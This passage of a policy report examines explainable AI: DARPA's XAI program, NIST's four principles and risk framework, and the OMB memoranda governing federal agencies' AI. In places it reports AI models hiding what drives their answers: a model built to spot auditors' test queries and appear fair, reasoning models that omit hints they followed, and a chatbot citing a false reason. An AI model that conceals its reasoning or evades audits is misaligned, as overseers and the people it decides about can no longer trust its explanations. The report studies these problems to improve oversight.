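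Turek also summed up the whole program, whose studies involved about 12,700 people. Users preferred systems that gave explanations. But explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for the user to need them, and the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. They helped more when the AI was wrong and were particularly useful in unusual cases.

About 10,800 participants (85%) took part unsupervised, for example through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. DARPA had planned to use such workers for frequent, cheap tests. But its intended users were expert analysts and operators, and it is unclear how well results from paid volunteers apply to them.

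Some of the successes concerned how much users trusted a system, rather than whether they trusted it at the right times. Turek reported that in UC Berkeley's work with self-driving cars, letting users give the car advice raised their trust well beyond what explanations alone achieved. He also credited the advice with making the cars safer. But higher trust is only good if users still doubt the car when it is about to make a mistake.

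The Texas group and its collaborators observed misplaced trust directly in a study of people using an explainable system that recognizes activities in cooking videos (Nourani, Roy, Block and colleagues, 2021, *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI Systems*). People who saw the system's strengths first relied on it too much and made more errors than people who saw its weaknesses first, but the second group underestimated what it could do.

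### What reached use

When the program began, its web page, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, promised a library of software modules that others could refine for defense or commercial applications. The program left a public toolkit, XAITK. One part of it, a package for making saliency maps, later became part of the Defense Department's collection of tools for testing AI models. There it serves test engineers rather than the analysts and operators DARPA had in mind.

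There is little evidence that the program's work was used in operations. DOT&E's *XAI* (2022), an entry on the website of the Pentagon's office for operational testing, describes a research project and no fielded system. The radiology work was a user study with a commercial partner. Carnegie Mellon University worked with the intelligence community's TrojAI program to build a tool for finding backdoors in image classifiers. Turek reported that, as of September 2020, a person using the tool did better than the automated detectors alone.

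Explanation methods also improved classifiers' accuracy without any user involved. Berkeley's Guided Zoom checks whether a classifier is relying on the same kind of visual evidence as in training, and revises the answer if it isn't. It raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.0% on pictures of birds and from 87.5% to 88.9% on pictures of aircraft.

In its 2018 budget document, DARPA called a new program, Assured Autonomy, "an outgrowth" of XAI. Unlike XAI, it aimed to use formal verification and monitoring to guarantee that learning systems stay within safety limits, whether or not an operator understands those systems.

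### Do explanations improve decisions?

Most explainable-AI researchers have not tested their explanations on people. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a defense research center, Ashley Suh and her colleagues set out to count the explainable-AI papers that report such tests. Their finding is the title of their 2025 paper, *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. DARPA's program was exceptional in testing explanations on users.

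Studies that test explanations on people have had discouraging results on average. *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu, Zhou et al., 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with an AI did worse on average than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Adding explanations made no significant difference.

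Language models have made the problem more pressing because they produce fluent explanations for anything. Kim, Vaughan, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, had 308 people answer factual questions with a model's help and found that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Letting users ask follow-up questions may not solve this. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, compared a chat interface for explanations with an ordinary dashboard. They found that people relied too much on the AI with both, and that a more capable chat assistant increased this overreliance.

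This seems to contradict Turek's finding that explanations help most when the AI is wrong. The most likely reconciliation is that an explanation helps when it makes the answer easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2023), people solved mazes with an AI's advice. Explanations that made checking easier reduced overreliance in hard mazes, where checking the advice unaided took a lot of work, but made little difference in easy ones, which fits Turek's point about difficulty.

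Users can check an explanation more easily when it cites specific facts. If an explanation says that a disability file shows two months of treatment, a caseworker can open the file and count. A general paragraph about the severity of the claimant's condition, even a well-written one, gives the caseworker no such fact to check. Consistent with this, people in the 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues relied less on the model's wrong answers when it cited sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

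## NIST's definitions: four principles and the "explainable and interpretable" trait

DARPA mostly tested whether explanations helped users, while NIST also wanted the explanations to be true. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues proposed four principles in August 2020 in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Draft)*. NIST held a workshop and took comments from banks, technology companies, researchers and others, then published the final version, *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, in September 2021.

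In 2019, Executive Order 13859 directed NIST to plan for technical standards. NIST's plan named explainability as one of seven properties of trustworthy AI, according to Inside Global Tech (2020), a law firm's blog.

### The four principles

The names of the principles stayed the same, but the definitions changed. ComplexDiscovery's *Content Assessment* (2020) reprinted the opening of the draft, which allows a comparison:

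| Principle | Draft, August 2020 | Final, September 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explanation | The system gives evidence or reasons for all outputs | The system gives or contains evidence or reasons for outputs, processes or both |
| Meaningful | Individual users can understand the explanation | The intended audience can understand it |
| Explanation accuracy | The explanation correctly reflects how the system produced the output | It correctly reflects the reason for the output, the system's process, or both |
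| Knowledge limits | The system operates only in the conditions it was designed for *or* when it is confident enough | The system operates only in those conditions *and* when it is confident enough |

The explanation principle is the weakest of the four. Phillips and colleagues set no quality standard for explanations, so even a wrong or unreadable one satisfies it. A system violates the principle only if it offers no explanation at all, such as one that returns "denied" and keeps no record of its reasons or how it works.

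Industry objected to the draft's phrase "all outputs". ITI (2020), a trade association of technology companies, read the draft as assuming that every AI system must be explainable. It gave the example of an app that turns a profile picture into a Renaissance portrait, which has little need for explanation. Google (2020) wanted general descriptions of a system to count, such as model cards, which are short documents about a model's design, limitations and proper uses. Both got much of what they asked for. In the final version, NIST accepted that some systems need no explanation and defined a system's "process" to include documentation and information about data. A lender could therefore satisfy this principle with a model card, without telling an applicant why the model rejected her.

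An explanation is meaningful if its intended audience understands it. A hospital would violate this principle if it gave a patient an engineer's debugging log. In NIST's announcement of the draft, Phillips used *Star Trek* characters to illustrate how a doctor may need only Spock's technical account of a recommended treatment, while the patient wants Kirk's account of how it relates to his life.

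The final definition requires understanding, but the draft, as quoted by Haga and Vickers (2020) of the Institute for Defense Analyses, would have accepted an explanation that was merely "useful to complete a task". The Center for Data Innovation (2020) complained that the draft switched between individual users and groups of users. The final wording refers to an intended audience, so a developer can write for a group. Commenters also objected that the draft's five categories of explanation, including "societal acceptance" and "owner benefit", were goals or circumstances rather than types. The final text sorts explanations by purpose and style instead, although its abstract still mentions five categories.

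Explanation accuracy is different from decision accuracy. An explanation violates the principle if it gives a reason that played no part in the decision, even when a lender's model correctly rejects someone who would have defaulted. If the model wrongly rejects a good customer, an explanation that accurately describes the bad reason for the rejection doesn't violate the principle.

Phillips and colleagues reviewed several ways to test this. With an image classifier, researchers can delete the pixels that an explanation marks as important and see how far the classifier's score falls. They can also scramble part of the network and generate the explanation again. If the explanation barely changes, it can't have depended much on what the network had learned.

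The review also covers SHAP, a widely used explanation method based on game theory. It treats the inputs as players on a team and credits each with its average contribution over every order in which they could join. In the invented disability claim, the longer treatment record adds 0.02 if it changes first (from 0.31 to 0.33) and 0.38 if it changes after the distance from the hospital (from 0.32 to 0.70), for an average of 0.20. Distance gets (0.01 + 0.37)/2 = 0.19. Together they account for the whole rise of 0.39, including the combined effect that changing one input at a time misses. But the figures depend on the comparison values the analyst chose. They might be quite different if the comparison were six months of treatment instead of twelve, so two honest analysts can disagree about the same model.

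Some explanation methods query a model with slightly altered inputs. The review describes an attack in which a dishonest developer builds a model that treats these artificial cases differently from real ones. The model could then discriminate against real applicants but appear fair whenever an auditor's software tested it.

An accurate explanation can also omit the most important fact. Patel (2020), who commented as an individual, imagined a self-driving car that hits a pedestrian while avoiding another car. The car's explanation is that it swerved "to avoid car-to-car collision". This is true and easy to understand, and Patel argued that it fits all four principles. NIST did not add a requirement that explanations be complete. The final version allows simple explanations that omit detail, on the grounds that some audiences need no more.

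The knowledge limits principle is about when a system should decline to answer. In NIST's example, a bird species classifier that is given a picture of an apple should report that it can't find a bird. If it is given a blurry picture of a bird, it should report that the image is too poor to identify the species. The draft allowed a system to operate under the conditions it was designed for "or" when it was sufficiently confident in its output. Read literally, a classifier that was very confident the apple was a robin would have complied. The final version replaced "or" with "and", so a system must meet both conditions.

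High confidence is a poor guide here because of how classifiers usually compute it. A typical network produces a number zₖ for each of its n classes and converts these numbers into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ)).

If a neural network's classes are all birds and it is shown a picture of an apple, its probabilities for the bird species still add up to 1, and one species may get nearly all of the probability. Future of Life Institute's *FLI Comments to NIST on Explainable AI Principles* (2021) raised this problem, called knowledge limits perhaps the most important of the four principles, and pointed NIST to research on detecting unfamiliar inputs.

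The Center for Data Innovation thought the principle gave the system a job that belongs to its operator, since only the operator knows the setting. That is partly right. A diagnostic model that never receives a patient's age can't detect that a hospital has started using it on children. But the operator can't tell that the model has low confidence in its reading of a particular scan unless the model reports it, so the system and the operator have to share the job. NIST kept the principle but found so little research on testing it that it left the principle out of its review of evaluation methods.

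### How people do on the same principles

Phillips and colleagues also asked whether people meet these standards when they explain their own decisions, and concluded that they mostly don't.

People can produce explanations on request, but putting a judgment into words can make it worse, particularly for experts whose skill has become automatic. Listeners often misunderstand the explanations. One body of research found that most types of explanation that forensic scientists give to juries are misleading or prone to confusion. People's explanations are also often inaccurate. In experiments on "choice blindness", people gave reasons for choices they had never made. People do better at recognizing their knowledge limits. They estimate their general ability badly, but their confidence in a particular decision predicts whether it is correct at better than chance.

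It is unclear what NIST's comparison with human explanations implies for AI. Haga and Vickers wanted NIST to cut the comparison because it included no metrics, and suggested that teachers or journalists, who explain things for a living, would make a better baseline. The Future of Life Institute worried that readers would take human performance as good enough for a machine. I think this worry is justified because a model with inaccurate explanations may affect every claim an agency receives, while a caseworker who misreports her reasons affects only the claims she handles. NIST kept human performance as a baseline but did not make it the standard for acceptable AI explanations.

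### What happened, how and why

Congress ordered a broader framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, as Wiley Connect's *NIST Releases AI Risk Management Framework* recounts. In the result, NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* of January 2023, "explainable and interpretable" is one of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. Explainability there means a representation of the mechanisms by which a system operates. Interpretability means the meaning of its output in the context of the purpose it was designed for. NIST matched each idea, along with transparency, to a question:

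- Transparency can answer what happened in the system.
- Explainability can answer how the system made a decision.
- Interpretability can answer why it made the decision, and what the decision means to the user.

In NIST's terms, then, a researcher in mechanistic interpretability, who studies how a network computes its answer, works on explainability.

NIST also wrote that the trait rests on the assumption that people perceive risk because they can't make sense of a system's output. This assumption fits a claimant puzzled by a letter, but not a Trojan, which is dangerous even when every output makes sense. NIST's remedies are descriptions of how the system functions and why it made a particular prediction. The passage doesn't require these descriptions to be true, but it refers readers to the four principles, which require accuracy.

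The framework turns its characteristics into tasks. Under MEASURE 2.9, an organization explains, validates and documents its model and interprets the output in context. MEASURE 2.8 covers risks to transparency and accountability. Knowledge limits are covered separately. The organization documents them under MAP 2.2, and under MEASURE 2.6 the system should fail safely when it operates beyond them. The framework doesn't set a passing score for any of these tasks.

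In July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and other content. Under MEASURE 2.9, NIST suggests techniques including counterfactual prompts, where a tester changes one element of a request and compares the answers. It also suggests documenting details such as the model's architecture, training data and fine-tuning. Elsewhere, NIST warns that a model may invent logic or citations to justify its answer, which can lead people to trust the answer when they shouldn't.

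### A loan denial

Suppose a bank's network gives a loan applicant a score of 0.42, below the cutoff of 0.50. The bank's letter lists high card balances, a short credit history and several recent credit applications as the main factors. To check the list, an analyst replaces the applicant's value for each factor with that of a typical approved customer.

| Factor changed | In the letter? | New score |
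| --- | --- | --- |
| Card balances | Yes | 0.49 |
| Length of credit history | Yes | 0.45 |
| Recent applications | Yes | 0.42 |
| Years in current job | No | 0.47 |

The letter satisfies the explanation principle, and most applicants would probably understand it. It fails on accuracy because it names a factor that had no effect and omits one that mattered more than credit history. That finding holds unless a check of combinations of factors shows otherwise. Knowledge limits would matter if the applicant had just moved from abroad and had no American credit record. A network trained only on people with long records should then pass the application to a human.

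Under the later framework, the bank's records of the model version, the data and the decision answer the "what" question. The analyst's table helps answer "how". The letter is meant to answer "why", and the bank might consider that question settled even though the letter is partly false. MEASURE 2.9 calls for validating the model but doesn't mention validating the explanation.

Lending law is stricter here than either NIST document. Burt and Hall (2020), in *Comments on NIST XAI Draft Whitepaper*, reminded NIST that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act already requires lenders to send notices to applicants they reject. Under the official commentary on the rule that implements the act, a lender that uses a scoring system may list only factors the system scored, and may not leave out a principal reason. The second requirement comes close to the completeness that Patel found lacking in NIST's principles.

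### A chatbot's false reason

Suppose an employee asks a chatbot which of two suppliers to choose and mentions that her boss likes supplier A. The chatbot recommends A, citing its faster deliveries. A colleague sends the same request but writes that the boss likes B, and the chatbot recommends B, again citing faster deliveries. The delivery facts are the same in both cases, so the boss's preference changed the recommendation.

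The answer easily satisfies the first two principles but fails on explanation accuracy, and its clarity makes that problem worse. It may also fail on knowledge limits, if the chatbot had too little information to choose between the suppliers and should have said so. In the framework's terms, the chatbot gave a "why" that the employee can understand and use, but its account of the "how" is wrong. The colleague's version of the request is a counterfactual prompt, so an organization that followed the generative AI profile would have a way to catch this error.

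*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens in models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored a certain answer, or metadata that contained the answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity wasn't the cause.

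In a second experiment, the researchers rewarded a model during training for following hints to wrong answers. The model learned to follow the hints more than 99% of the time, but in most training environments it mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

These models date from early 2025, and the percentages may not apply to newer ones. The test also makes concealment easier, because a model can follow a hint without writing out any reasoning. On a long task where a model needs its written steps to reach the answer, those steps are more likely to show what it is doing. Still, a user who asks a chatbot for its reasons is often in the situation the study tested, because the model could have reached its answer some other way.

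### No metric and no threshold

Chen and colleagues' study quantified explanation accuracy, which NIST's report does not do. Burt and Hall, whose firm advises companies on AI and law, told NIST that major lenders and other companies needed official guidance on measuring it. In their experience, well-meaning organizations feared spending years and millions of dollars on explanations, only to learn that the method was inaccurate or that regulators would not accept it. They proposed practical tests, such as building artificial data in which the true causes of each outcome are known and checking whether the method finds them, or making a small change to the model and checking whether the explanations stay stable.

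ITI agreed that the principles were "not quantifiable" but drew the opposite conclusion, asking NIST to state that nobody should use them yet to test or certify products, because a certificate might create false confidence. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce broadly supported the principles and asked NIST to stay flexible in a young field.

Developers, regulators and customers want different things from an explanation, so Phillips and colleagues at NIST argued that accuracy metrics may not be "universal or absolute" and that measurement methods have to adapt to the audience. When the draft came out, Phillips told NIST's news office, "I don't think we know yet what the right benchmarks are for explainability".

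This is a good answer for the meaningful principle, because no single reading test could suit both a radiologist and a patient. It is much weaker for explanation accuracy. The loan applicant may want more or less detail, but her preference doesn't change whether her recent applications affected the score. NIST could have recommended a procedure, such as changing the listed factors and reporting how far the score moves, and let each industry decide how large an error to tolerate. The final report reviews many such procedures but does not choose among them.

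On its *AI Research* (2020) page about explainability, NIST also promised measurement methods and, eventually, a "metrologist's guide" to AI systems. The page now has a notice that NIST no longer updates it.

### Adoption and revision

Some organizations have built on the framework, but there is little evidence that it changed anyone's explanations. The State Department wrote a companion profile on human rights, and Japanese and Arabic translations exist, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2025). Federal agencies' binding duties come from Executive Order 13960 and OMB's memoranda, not from the framework. Explanations matter a great deal in finance, but no financial regulator has adopted the framework as a rule, according to Data Science & Engineering Experts' *NIST AI RMF 1.0 × Financial Services Implementation Guide* (2026), a vendor's guide that still recommends it to banks.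 A 2025 Texas law gives a company a defense against claims under that law if it found the violation through its own internal review and substantially complies with the generative AI profile or a comparable framework.

A count of the framework's adopters would show little about explanations, because an organization can choose which of the framework's tasks to carry out and could skip MEASURE 2.9. In 2023, NIST left it to future evaluations to determine whether the framework makes systems more trustworthy.

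The 2025 AI Action Plan recommended that NIST revise the framework to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Obvious candidates for removal in version 1.0 are a category of tasks on workforce diversity and a task on the environmental impact of training models. The passage on explainability and interpretability mentions none of these subjects, so NIST could follow the recommendation fully without changing the definitions. By June 2026, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page carried a one-line notice that version 1.0 "is being revised", with no draft or reason given. NIST had also started on another profile, for operators of critical infrastructure, and released a concept note for it in April 2026.

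## Understandable AI inside federal agencies: Executive Order 13960 and the OMB memoranda

NIST's definitions are voluntary, but Executive Order 13960 has required civilian agencies to make their own AI understandable since President Trump signed it on December 3, 2020. OMB then wrote memoranda telling agencies how to do this. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler, 2025) calls such documents "intermediate instruments" because they convert broad principles into procedures that officials can follow. In the memoranda, OMB mostly turned the duty to make AI understandable into duties to test it, document it and let people appeal its decisions.

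### Nine principles and a duty to fix or retire

Under the order, AI in civilian agencies must be lawful, purposeful, accurate, safe, understandable, traceable, regularly monitored, transparent and accountable. Three of these principles concern understanding, and their wording in the Federal Register varies in strength:

- **Understandable.** Agencies "shall ensure" that the "operations and outcomes" of their AI are "sufficiently understandable by subject matter experts, users, and others, as appropriate".
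- **Traceable.** The design, purchase and use of AI, and its relevant inputs and outputs, "should be well documented and traceable, as appropriate and to the extent practicable".
- **Transparent.** Agencies "shall be transparent in disclosing relevant information" about their use of AI to Congress, the public and other appropriate stakeholders, again to the extent practicable.

"Operations" covers how a system works and "outcomes" covers what it produces, so the first principle requires more than a reason for each decision. But the order gives no test for "sufficiently". The claimant in the invented disability case falls under "others, as appropriate", so the agency decides whether she needs to understand anything. The order uses the weaker verb "should" for traceability, although it is probably the easiest of the three to achieve, since an agency can keep good records about a network that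 nobody understands.

Besides defense and intelligence, the order exempts independent regulatory agencies, AI research, and AI embedded in common commercial products such as word processors. Companies have since built language models into word processors, which makes that last exemption more significant than it looked in 2020.

The order required each agency to make an annual inventory of its current and planned uses of AI, except classified and sensitive ones, and to publish it as far as practicable. Its strongest provision required the agency to check the AI it already used against the order and, within 120 days of finishing the inventory, to have an approved plan to fix or retire each application that fell short. Because one of the order's principles was that AI should be understandable, an agency that could not make a system understandable enough was supposed to stop using it.

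The president gave a council of chief information officers 60 days to set the format for the inventories. Agencies then had 180 days to complete their first inventories, another 120 to write the plans and another 180 to carry them out, so the schedule ended in late May 2022. However, they only had to "strive" to meet the last deadline, within their existing resources. Each agency's own officials approved its plan, and the order assigned no outside body to judge whether a system was understandable enough.

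Congress later required the inventories by statute in the 2022 Advancing American AI Act, which OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) cites alongside the order as a source of the duty to report. The act gives the order's principles weaker support, requiring OMB only to "consider" them when it writes guidance, according to the text reprinted by CustomsMobile. If a president revoked the order, agencies would still have to keep inventories, but their direct duty to make AI understandable would end.

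### Guidance for regulators of private AI

About two weeks before the order, OMB issued M-21-06, *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2020). It covers how agencies should regulate AI outside government and expressly excludes the government's own use, although people sometimes confuse it with the rules for agencies' own AI.

OMB said in this memorandum that disclosure could help non-experts understand how an application works and help technical experts understand how it made a given decision. This division doesn't suit someone like the disability claimant, who is not an expert but wants to know about the decision in her own case.

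M-21-06 did not require any company to explain its AI systems. OMB told regulators to consider whether existing law was sufficient before asking for more disclosure, and to consider how people could use the disclosed information to cause harm. It also warned them against holding AI to "an impossibly high standard" and asked them to compare an AI system's risks with those of whatever it would replace. That comparison is sensible, but it is hard to make for errors that nobody can see, which is one reason to want disclosure.

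### M-24-10 and the footnote on explanations

In March 2024, OMB issued the first detailed rules for agencies' own use of AI, as Executive Order 14110 required. *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, known as M-24-10, concentrates on two categories. AI is "rights-impacting" if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights, opportunities or access to services. It is "safety-impacting" if its output could significantly affect things like human life or critical infrastructure. Agencies had until December 1, 2024 to adopt minimum practices for both categories or stop using any AI that did not comply.

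Several of the practices required agencies to inform people about their use of AI. An agency had to describe the system in plain language in its public inventory and notify people who interacted with a service that relied on the AI and were likely to be affected by it. If rights-impacting AI led to a decision against someone, such as a denial of benefits, the agency had to notify that person and explain how to appeal, where an appeal was available.

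OMB required agencies to "abide by any existing obligations to provide explanations" but did not create a new right to an explanation, so the duty depended on the law that already applied to the program. In a footnote, OMB said a good explanation might cover how and why the agency made the decision. Agencies did not have to give a perfect account, since "exact explanations of AI decisions may not be technically feasible", but they should still describe the "general nature" of the decision through the data it relied on, the design of the AI and the wider process around it. Explanations should be "technologically valid, meaningful, useful, and as simply stated as possible", and more thorough for riskier decisions.

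The footnote is close to NIST's four principles. Both use the word "meaningful", and "technologically valid" presumably rules out an explanation that misdescribes the model. OMB was also right that nobody can give an exact and readable account of a large network's decision. The weak point is the phrase "general nature", because an agency could send every claimant the same paragraph about a statistical model that considers medical and work history. That paragraph would be valid and simple, but a claimant wouldn't learn from it that her file showed only two months of treatment.

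Another requirement came closer to addressing how a model works. Agencies had to document when their data contained information about protected classes such as race or age. OMB said they should also assess whether the model could foreseeably use other facts as proxies for a protected characteristic, and whether this would significantly influence its performance. In the disability example, distance from the nearest hospital might stand in for race in some regions. An analyst could not tell from the overall error rate alone whether the network uses distance that way.

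### What commenters asked for

OMB had published a draft in November 2023 and received about 200 written comments. It answered them in *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), the best record of what OMB considered and rejected.

Some commenters wanted agencies to publish source code and training data, along with a technical analysis and a plain-language explanation of each system. OMB declined because existing laws and policies limit what agencies may publish about matters such as law enforcement and personal information. It also declined to set detailed requirements for notices, reasoning that government decisions vary too much for a uniform rule. Both answers have some merit, but neither explains why OMB could not have asked for a short analysis of each system with the sensitive parts removed.

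Others feared that an agency could use a waiver to escape constitutional notice requirements. OMB replied that its practices add to existing law and do not replace it. If a chief AI officer waives OMB's requirement to notify a claimant, the agency still owes that claimant due process. To address concerns that these officers had too much discretion, OMB required them to certify their waivers every year and publish a summary of each one.

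Stanford RegLab (2024), a research group that works with government agencies, warned by contrast that special appeals against AI could in some cases bring a system "to its knees". On opt-outs, it gave the extreme example of the Postal Service, which can't let people opt out of having a machine read the digits on their mail. OMB limited the opt-out to cases where it was "practicable" and let agencies use their existing appeals processes.

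OMB also refused to extend the rules to programs that states run with federal money. Both of the real benefits disputes described earlier, in Idaho and Arkansas, were about state Medicaid programs, so M-24-10 would not have helped the people in either case. Its replacement also covers only AI that federal agencies use or acquire.

Both memoranda also exclude systems that follow only rules written by people, so they do not cover a benefits formula that officials wrote by hand, however hard it is to follow. A simple scorecard counts as AI if a program learned the points from past claims, because OMB considers no system too simple to qualify.

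### What changed in April 2025

The Trump administration replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21 on the grounds that the rules were slowing agencies down. Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, said in a White House release (2025) that agencies had fallen behind in adopting AI "largely due to unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes".

| | Executive Order 13960 | M-24-10 | M-25-21 |
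| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Systems | Civilian AI, except research and common commercial products | Rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI | High-impact AI |
| Explanation | "Sufficiently understandable" operations and outcomes | Only what existing law requires, with advice on content | No separate duty; policies should favor more explainable models |
| Notice to individuals | None specified | To people likely to feel the AI's effects and people it decides against | Only in pilots, when possible |
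| Documentation | Inventory; traceable records where practicable | Inventory; impact assessment; origin of data | Inventory; impact assessment; summary of data; signed acceptance of risk |
| Human review and appeal | None specified | Both, plus an opt-out, where practicable | Both, "when appropriate" |
| Deadline | In stages, to about May 2022 | December 1, 2024 | April 3, 2026 |
| Exceptions | By type of agency and system | Waivers; extensions of up to a year | Waivers; limited pilots |

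OMB merged the two older categories into one, "high-impact". It kept the inventories, testing before use, impact assessments, human review and the rule that agencies must stop using AI that doesn't comply. Both memoranda allow a waiver when meeting a requirement would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*, a law firm's summary, nevertheless lists waivers among the key differences. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, more accurately describes the 2025 version as similar in its elements but more flexible, with more left to each agency.

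Most of what OMB removed would have been visible to the people affected by AI decisions. In AGORA's copy of M-25-21, the main text has no requirement to tell people that AI contributed to a decision against them, no reference to existing duties to explain, and no general right to opt out. It also drops the assessment of proxies, though agencies must still describe any data on protected classes and monitor for violations of civil rights law. Operators must still be trained to "interpret and act on" the AI's output, but the text no longer mentions automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion too readily.

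M-25-21 exempts small, short pilots from the minimum practices if, among other conditions, people can choose whether to take part "when possible", with enough notice to decide. Oddly, a claimant might therefore learn about the network and decline it during the pilot, then lose both the notice and the choice once the agency adopted it for everyone.

The case for removing the opt-out is reasonable. An agency that offers one has to keep a second, human process running, and for a routine system the cost could exceed the benefit. Removing the notice is harder to justify. Agencies already send letters when they deny benefits, and adding a sentence would take very little work.

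OMB gave agencies 270 days, until late December 2025, to update their internal policies, which should favor models that are "inherently more explainable" and need less data and computing power. The preference for explainable models matches Rudin's advice and isn't limited to high-impact uses. But OMB set no test for it and didn't ask agencies to justify choosing an opaque model. Agencies had the same 270 days to write policies on generative AI, even though large language models are opaque and need large amounts of data and computing power.

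### The denied claim under each version

The disability network that scored a claimant 0.31 shows what these differences amount to.

Under the 2020 order alone, the agency would list the network in its inventory and decide whether people could understand it well enough. If not, the agency would have to fix the network or plan to retire it. The claimant would receive nothing from this process, although she might find the network in the public inventory if she knew to look.

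M-24-10 would have given the disability claimant much more protection. The agency would have had to test the network in realistic conditions and have someone outside the development team review the results. It would also have had to tell her, in the denial letter or a separate notice, that AI had contributed to the decision. Where practicable, she could have asked for a person to decide her claim from the beginning. The law governing disability benefits would still have determined what reasons, if any, the letter had to give.

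M-25-21 keeps the testing and the human review but no longer requires the agency to tell her that the network exists. She could appeal on the ground that her medical evidence was stronger than the agency thought, but she would have no reason to argue that the network had misread her file, or to ask whether it made the same mistake with other people. A reviewer who sees only the score can't raise those points for her either, because the reviewer can't tell which facts produced the 0.31.

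None of the three versions requires the agency to find out why the network returned 0.31. The order comes closest because it calls for understandable operations as well as outcomes, but it is also the least specific about what an agency must do.

### Who decides that a use is high-impact

All of these protections apply only if the agency decides that a use is high-impact. OMB presumes that uses in law enforcement, federal hiring and benefits are high-impact, but only when the AI's output is a "principal basis" for the decision.

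The presumption has become easier to rebut. Under M-24-10, only the chief AI officer could rebut it, based on a documented risk assessment, and had to report the decision to OMB within 30 days. Under M-25-21, "an appropriate agency official" can rebut it but must notify the chief AI officer in writing, and OMB receives the determination only on request. Agencies must still publish a summary of each determination.

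In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which sets hiring policy for the government, told agencies that some uses of AI in hiring probably don't need the stricter treatment required for high-impact AI. These include supporting the evaluation of applicants and checking quality before a job offer, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). Yet OMB's list of presumed high-impact purposes includes pre-employment screening and hiring. The two positions are compatible only if the AI's output isn't a principal basis for the hiring decision.

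Experiments on explanations have found that people often follow an AI's advice even when it is wrong, so a score that officially only supports a decision can determine it in practice. An agency could test this by having staff decide the same 1,000 cases with and without the score. If the decisions differ in 200 cases, while two groups working without the score differ in only 50, the score has a large influence. OMB doesn't require such a test, but it says a use can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision, so an agency can't avoid that classification just by having someone sign off.

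### Documents from vendors

Agencies buy much of their AI, and they can't explain or document a product if the seller won't tell them about it. In 2024, OMB recommended that they obtain model cards, similar documents and information on where the training data came from, but it made no contract terms mandatory. In M-25-21, OMB encouraged agencies "where practicable" to document a product's capabilities, limitations and data, and left the rest of the subject to a companion memorandum on procurement, M-25-22. Hunton's summary of the two memoranda emphasizes faster purchasing and a strong preference for American products.

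In July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, on what he called "woke AI", which requires the language models that agencies buy to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), or M-26-04, carries out that order and sets firmer documentation requirements than earlier policy did. According to GovWin's *White House Expands Stance on Federal AI Regulation*, agencies must obtain at least the vendor's acceptable use policy; model, system or data cards; resources for users; and a way for users to give feedback.

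In M-26-04, OMB made model cards, previously a recommendation, a minimum requirement for language models to check for political bias. Agencies can also use the cards to find out, for example, what a model is unsuited for. But a model card doesn't explain particular answers, and the vendor usually writes it. Hickok (2026) criticized the memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

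### What the inventories can show

The inventories are the main public evidence of how agencies apply these rules. For the 2025 round, agencies had to report their inventories to OMB by December 22, 2025 and publish them by January 28, 2026. Summaries of waivers were due by April 3, 2026, which was also the deadline for the minimum practices.

OMB lets agencies report 20 common uses together, such as drafting documents, writing code and sorting email, unless a use is high-impact. Every other use gets its own entry with up to 23 general fields, such as the problem it addresses, its outputs, the vendor and the data. The entry for a deployed high-impact use has nine more fields. Seven of these are multiple-choice questions, including whether the agency has tested the AI, completed an impact assessment, trained its operators and set up an appeal process.

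No field records whether anyone can explain the system's outputs, whether the agency chose an interpretable model, or whether it tells people that AI affected their case. The closest question is whether operators are trained to interpret the output. An agency could answer "yes" after a one-hour course on reading scores from 0 to 1, even if neither the instructor nor the vendor knew what produced the scores. A change in the number of high-impact uses or waivers would therefore be weak evidence of whether agencies understand their AI.

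*Comments on OMB 2023 0020 Draft Guidance for Agency Use of AI* (2023), from the advocacy group Center for Democracy & Technology, had proposed more useful inventories that would show each system's risk category, any waiver and the impact assessment itself. The 2025 inventory fields record whether a use is high-impact and whether the agency has completed an impact assessment, and they briefly describe the potential impacts. Agencies publish summaries of waivers separately. The full assessment would be much better evidence because it has to cover the quality of the data, the model's suitability and any concerns that the independent reviewer raised.

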